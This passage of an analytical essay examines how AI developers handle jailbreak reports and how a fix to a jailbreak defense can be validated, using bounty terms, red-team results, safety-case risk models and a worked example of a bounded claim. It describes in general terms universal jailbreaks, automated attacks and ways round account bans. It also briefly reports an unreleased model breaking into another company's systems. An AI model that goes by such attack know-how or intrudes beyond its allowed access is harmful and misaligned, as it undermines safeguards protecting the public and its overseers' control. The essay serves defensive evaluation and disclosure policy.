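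Many companies offer no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Google points people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe a technique, no acknowledgment and no promise of a response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

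Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that people who are rejected by the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties, or who won't sign the non-disclosure agreements, have nowhere safe to report biological and chemical jailbreaks. This seems too strong for Anthropic, which also has a public form for biological jailbreaks. But many researchers would still have to rely on personal contacts, as the two say they have done.

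Even good contacts with developers don't guarantee a repair. Gleave, of FAR.AI, reports that the developers he deals with decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

Researchers also face legal risk. Looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Companies often promise not to take action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks. A cautious researcher might therefore stop testing or keep quiet about what they found.

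Developers have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help people sue a company for negligence. This could explain SpaceXAI's silence, but so could a shortage of staff to handle reports.

Confidentiality is better justified, because anyone can use a universal jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the developer can block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but argue that the current agreements go much further than necessary. Anthropic's agreement covers even repaired jailbreaks, which would be less risky to publish. In their view, this mainly protects the company's reputation, and it hides how quickly the company responds.

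The agreements can also keep a report from other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to one company's bounty may also send it to another. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers to send each organization a separate report when a vulnerability affects several AI services. However, that policy covers Anthropic's websites, applications and other online systems, and the jailbreak bounty has its own terms. A technique could therefore remain usable on one company's model long after another company has blocked it.

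Strict terms may drive some people away. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on a black market. Others post their findings on social media, which informs the developer and potential attackers at the same time. These reactions distort estimates of a defense's lifespan in opposite directions, because a private sale hides the break, while a public post can make it look more sudden than it was.

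Anthropic used more open terms for the HackerOne program it launched when Fable 5 returned. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The program doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why these terms are so much better than those for biology. Another possible reason is that biological information is more dangerous to leak, since patching a model doesn't take back instructions that someone has already copied.

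Useful measures of the program's value would be how many jailbreaks Anthropic reproduced, how severe they were, how long each took to repair and whether the person who reported it could still break the new version. The number of reports would be less useful, because many could be duplicates or minor.

### Proposals for better reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year and on a wide range of harms, instead of running short bounties on particular products. They say researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but should be free to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. Researchers should also be able to notify governments and other affected developers straight away.

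The two want an independent organization to grade jailbreaks, receive the reports, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would give developers limited time for repairs before the researcher could publish. It would also publish how often people break each model, how severe the breaks are and how long the repairs take.

Such an organization might have helped in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic would have received the same written report as the government, along with an independent judgment of its severity. The government could still have ordered the suspension, but both sides would at least have known they were discussing the same jailbreak.

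The model for reporting AI flaws is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

This system works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A waiting period of a few months works well if the developer can repair the flaw in that time. If a jailbreak exploits an ability that the model needs for legitimate work, the period may end while the technique still works, perhaps on several companies' models. Keeping the full prompts confidential makes publication less dangerous, but a skilled attacker might still rebuild the technique from a general description. The independent organization would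 then need the power to extend the waiting period, and a rule to stop developers from using extensions to hide that they had neglected a repair.

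## When a fix can count as validated

The speed at which experts break jailbreak defenses doesn't show that no fix can ever be validated. Some defenses have survived for a long time, but it doesn't follow that a fix is validated once enough hours pass without a break. Correcting these two inferences leads to a more modest claim that a developer can defend.

### The argument from quick breaks

1. A fix is validated only if it withstands the attackers it will meet.
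2. Strong experts have broken every system they tested.
3. Therefore, no fix is validated.

A claim that a defense withstands attacks needs a time limit. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist power tools, and developers could rate jailbreak defenses the same way. A safe that can eventually be opened is still useful because it only has to hold until a guard or the police arrive. But someone who jailbreaks a model may go unnoticed for months, so a defense that resists for seven hours helps only if the developer is likely to notice the attack soon.

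The claim about experts comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, which had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. Its testers had inside information that real attackers lack, and some later tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak of the most serious kind. But those few results are weak evidence against such a consistent record, so a cautious developer should assume that experts with enough time will break its next system too.

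Most of the attackers a defense meets are not experts. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A defense that experts break in a day might still stop nearly all attackers like this.

The best reply is that novices can copy or buy a jailbreak instead of finding one themselves. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave of FAR.AI compares jailbreaks of the best-defended models to unknown software flaws, which are valuable to whoever holds them. This reply is therefore strong only after an expert's technique starts to circulate.

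### The argument from survival

1. Testers spent many hours attacking the fix without finding a universal jailbreak.
2. The testers resemble real attackers.
3. The system is unchanged.
4. Therefore, the fix is validated.

By the rule of three, a test that finds no breaks only sets an upper limit on how often they occur, so "many hours" has to mean many compared with the length of the attack the developer expects. Universal jailbreaks may also be the wrong thing to count, especially for cyberattacks. A developer can address both problems by stating the limit and counting a type of break that suits the threat, but its conclusion must then be restricted to that limit and that type of break.

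Testers differ from criminals in skill, motives and access, but Clymer and colleagues persuasively argue that testers needn't resemble real attackers if they are at least as capable. They propose that the developer hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success, and give them at least as much information and money as an attacker would have.

This answer works for one attacker at a time. After release, far more people can attack a model than any company could hire to test it, and only one of them has to find a universal jailbreak and publish it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue while the model is in use. They would also let testers search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could.

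Developers rarely leave hosted systems unchanged for long, and they shouldn't, because freezing a system to preserve a test result would leave known jailbreaks unrepaired. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the tested safeguards be a conservative stand-in for the ones in use. Under that rule, a developer could keep the result after adding a layer of defense, but not after removing one. Retraining a classifier is harder to judge, because it can reopen old weaknesses.

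The argument also depends on the unstated premise that next month's attackers will have the same tools as last month's testers, which no developer controls.

It makes more sense to call a fix validated when evidence supports a stated claim about which attackers it withstands and how much effort they put in than to treat validation as all-or-nothing, as both arguments do. Whether that protection is enough depends on what the developer needs the defense to do.

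### Making breaks costly, narrow and easy to detect

With Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and shut down successful attacks quickly. By this standard, a fix can be worthwhile even if someone eventually gets past it.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that delay is valuable because it gives governments and others time to prepare. The cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so someone will eventually offer that ability without good safeguards. Strong defenses on the most capable models postpone this, and the institute calls the interval an "adaptation buffer".

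By the same reasoning, a defense only needs to last until models that anyone can download have the ability it restricts. If those models catch up in four to eight months, as the estimates cited by the institute suggest, a classifier that restricts the ability for two years adds little protection after the first eight months.

Gleave has worked on defense for a decade and spent most of that time convinced that the problem was unsolvable, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages. An attacker can defeat an image classifier by getting it to mislabel one altered picture, whereas a language model has to understand the harmful request and keep complying through a long answer without any monitor noticing. The Cognitive Revolution reports that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The UK institute often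 needed only hours for pre-release versions of GPT-5.6, though it had inside information. Gleave is more pessimistic about requests useful to both attackers and defenders, which are common in cybersecurity.

The main objection is that defenses don't stay hard to break. Attack tools improve, and someone who has built an automated attack can reuse it on the next system. The UK institute's automated attack has already found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Publishing a jailbreak reduces the effort per attacker much further. If one person spends 100 hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, the work averages six minutes per person.

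A developer can reply that it also learns what to block from published jailbreaks. Many people can use a public jailbreak until the developer repairs the defense, while a secret one may last longer but reach fewer people. This is a good reply if the developer responds quickly, but outsiders have tested detection and response much less than resistance to attack. For example, OpenAI had switched off account bans when the UK institute tested its biology safeguards in 2025.

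Gleave considers account bans weak because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, yet he says everyone he knows there has one. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each new account cost money without forcing users to identify themselves.

Anthropic says its layered defense makes Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. That benchmark is also questionable, because if every developer adopted it, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest.

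### Standards for judging a defense

A developer that aims to make attacks harder still has to decide whether a particular defense makes them hard enough. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, wrote an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk in a particular use. Developers also set requirements in their own safety frameworks.

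| Standard | Evidence it demands | Who judges | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Standard | Common public techniques, alone or combined, don't reliably get harmful help | FAR.AI, with automated graders | A new model or a revised standard |
| UK institute's principles | Tests against requirements the developer has stated | The developer, with outside testers or reviewers | A reassessment in which the safeguards fall short |
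| Safety case | Red-team results that imply a risk below a set threshold | The developer, using experts' estimates | A forecast above the threshold, or a failed assumption |
| Developers' frameworks | Safeguards that satisfy the company's own wording | Mainly the developer | A new assessment or a revised framework |

The Minimal Standard is most informative when a model fails. Timm and colleagues based it on defenses that several developers already use and have described publicly, so a failure means better engineering could have stopped the attack. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the first version leaves out adaptive attacks and tasks with tools. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defenses improve. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which seems a reasonable use for a minimum standard.

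Passing one kind of test may be weak evidence that a defense will pass another. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, found that results from single messages didn't predict results from longer conversations for any of the six models it covered. It also found that each of the single-message defenses it tested made some attacks more successful. It recommends that anyone assessing a defense first write down the defense's assumptions about attacks, then report increases in attack success as prominently as reductions.

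*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) first measures how a system handles plain harmful requests, then whether that behavior holds up under attack. Two systems with similar scores on plain requests can differ greatly in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. A system that was already unsafe may score only slightly worse under attack, so a small drop doesn't validate a defense by itself.

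UK AISI's process starts earlier, with the developer stating what its safeguards are required to do, which attackers it has in mind, and what it assumes about those attackers. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and combines all of this in a written justification. UK AISI wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence, and would like developers to publish the justification, with redactions if necessary.

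These steps would make a developer's claim much clearer, but they don't set a pass mark. One developer might require that a novice still fail to break the fix after a month of trying, another that an expert fail after a day, and both could be following the steps.

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* to make results more comparable. The report recommends that companies use shared benchmarks, publish how often they block harmless requests, and assess each major version of a product separately. Separate assessments matter for fixes because a classifier update tested in a public chat service may not protect a version with looser settings for vetted customers. GovAI also proposes combining results into "safeguard levels" that would indicate which attackers a set of defenses can handle.

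### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues goes furthest in connecting test results to a decision. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, while the developer records how long each tester spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they complete. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

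Testers keep their accounts during the test because frequent bans would interrupt them. The developer instead adds the time they would have spent replacing banned accounts, which it estimates from a separate test of how hard replacement is. It then combines and extends the testers' results to estimate E(*r*), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

The next step is to estimate how much this delay reduces risk. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes *Q* requests a day. After *r* requests, they have worked for *r*/*Q* days and have some chance *p* of carrying out their attack. With safeguards, they reach the same chance later:

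*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + E(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they are willing to work, and how much damage a success would do. Together, these figures give the expected damage per year. The developer subtracts the damage it would expect if the model didn't exist, and compares the remainder with a threshold.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that requires 300 answers from a model, and anyone who gets all 300 has a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, they get ten answers a day and finish in 30 days. If half of them are willing to work that long, there will be 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 successful attacks a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only one attacker in ten will work for 90 days, the number falls to 0.1 a year. If 0.04 attacks a year would succeed without the model,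 the model adds 0.06 attacks a year with safeguards and 0.46 without them. A developer with a threshold of 0.1 added attacks a year could release the model with safeguards.

If someone then published a universal jailbreak, the extra 60 days would disappear and the added risk would eventually return to 0.46, though attackers would still need weeks to do the rest of the work. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk passed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer promises to improve its safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. This is probably the best reply to the objection that every attacker can use one public technique.

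Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation behind this estimate as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious versions of them. Their simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt attacks, which seems optimistic. They also say the method is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers or a few days, so it probably can't be used for many cyberattacks.

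### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers' own frameworks influence releases more directly, but their wording is less precise. In its *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this standard very vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

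OpenAI promised to publish reports on how well its safeguards work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't increase. A defense that failed the old requirements could then pass without being improved.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself in August. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability.

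Anthropic's policy has changed even more. A May 2025 version required the company to check whether its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability.

That phrase alone doesn't specify how skilled the attackers are or how often they may succeed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

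A claim that a defense meets Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy should name the version, because Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and the version number rose from 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Anthropic describes its changes to the policy text in version 3.1 as minor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, provides for risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them.

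New laws use these frameworks to hold developers accountable, which is partly why Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria. According to another commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave decent evidence that their biology safeguards were robust, but the evidence fell short of a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, according to the same commentary.

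### A bounded claim

A developer that has just updated a classifier may not have time for a full safety case, but it can still say exactly what its tests support. An invented developer might publish this claim:

> Classifier 4.2 protects model M in our public chat service, with blocking set to level 7. In September 2026, 30 paid testers attacked it for 60 hours each. All had broken a commercial model before, and they used ordinary accounts and any public tools they liked. None found a single technique that got detailed answers to at least eight of ten secret biology questions. We are 95% confident that no more than one in ten attackers like these would succeed within 60 hours. This claim expires on December 31, 2026, or sooner if the system or the available attacks change.

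The "one in ten" comes from treating each tester as one trial. If a share *s* of such attackers could succeed within 60 hours, the chance that all 30 testers would fail is (1 − *s*)^30, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 9.5%. Counting people rather than hours avoids assuming that a tester's first hour is as productive as the sixtieth. However, the result doesn't cover someone who works for 200 hours or several experts working together.

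The claim is also weaker than it may sound, because the test results would be compatible with a 99% chance that at least one of 50 attackers like these would succeed if each spent 60 hours on the classifier. The developer would need a plan that includes a way to detect the jailbreak and a deadline for fixing it. It should also publish how many harmless requests level 7 blocks, and have someone outside the company grade the answers.

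### What would void the claim

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives several reasons to retest a system, such as a new way for customers to access the model or a newly discovered way around its safeguards. Changes like these can void the hypothetical developer's claim before December 31, even if nobody reports a break.

If the developer replaces model M with a more capable model, N, and keeps classifier 4.2, the claim doesn't apply to N. N may decode disguised messages that the classifier can't, and its answers may be more dangerous when the classifier fails. The claim still applies to M as long as the developer offers it with the same protections.

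Suppose instead that biologists complain about false alarms, and the developer lowers the blocking level from 7 to 5. This change immediately voids the claim. The developer can replay September's attacks at the new level, and if one of them now gets eight answers, the looser classifier has failed the test. If none does, the result is encouraging but incomplete, because the testers were looking for gaps at level 7 and might have tried other things at level 5. If the developer raised the level to 8 and changed nothing else, the classifier would still block everything it blocked before, so the claim would still hold, but the published false-alarm rate would be out of date.

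If researchers publish a new class of attack in November that none of the testers used, the September results remain accurate, but attackers can now use a public method that nobody has tried on classifier 4.2. The developer should withdraw the claim until it has tested the method. A few hours of testing might be enough to show that the method gets past the classifier, but restoring the original claim would take another group of testers who each spent 60 hours using it.

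Attacks can also become faster without any new technique. Suppose someone releases a free program that lets attackers do the same work ten times as fast. An attacker who uses it for 60 hours can do as much as a September tester could in 600. If breaks occur at a steady rate, the upper limit on this attacker's chance of success rises from about 10% to 63%, even though the classifier hasn't changed since September.

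A published universal jailbreak cuts the work of getting past a classifier to minutes. One successful attacker wouldn't contradict a claim that up to one in ten attackers may succeed, but the claim no longer describes the attackers the classifier faces once the technique is public. If the developer blocks the technique with classifier 4.3, that version needs new tests and a new claim.
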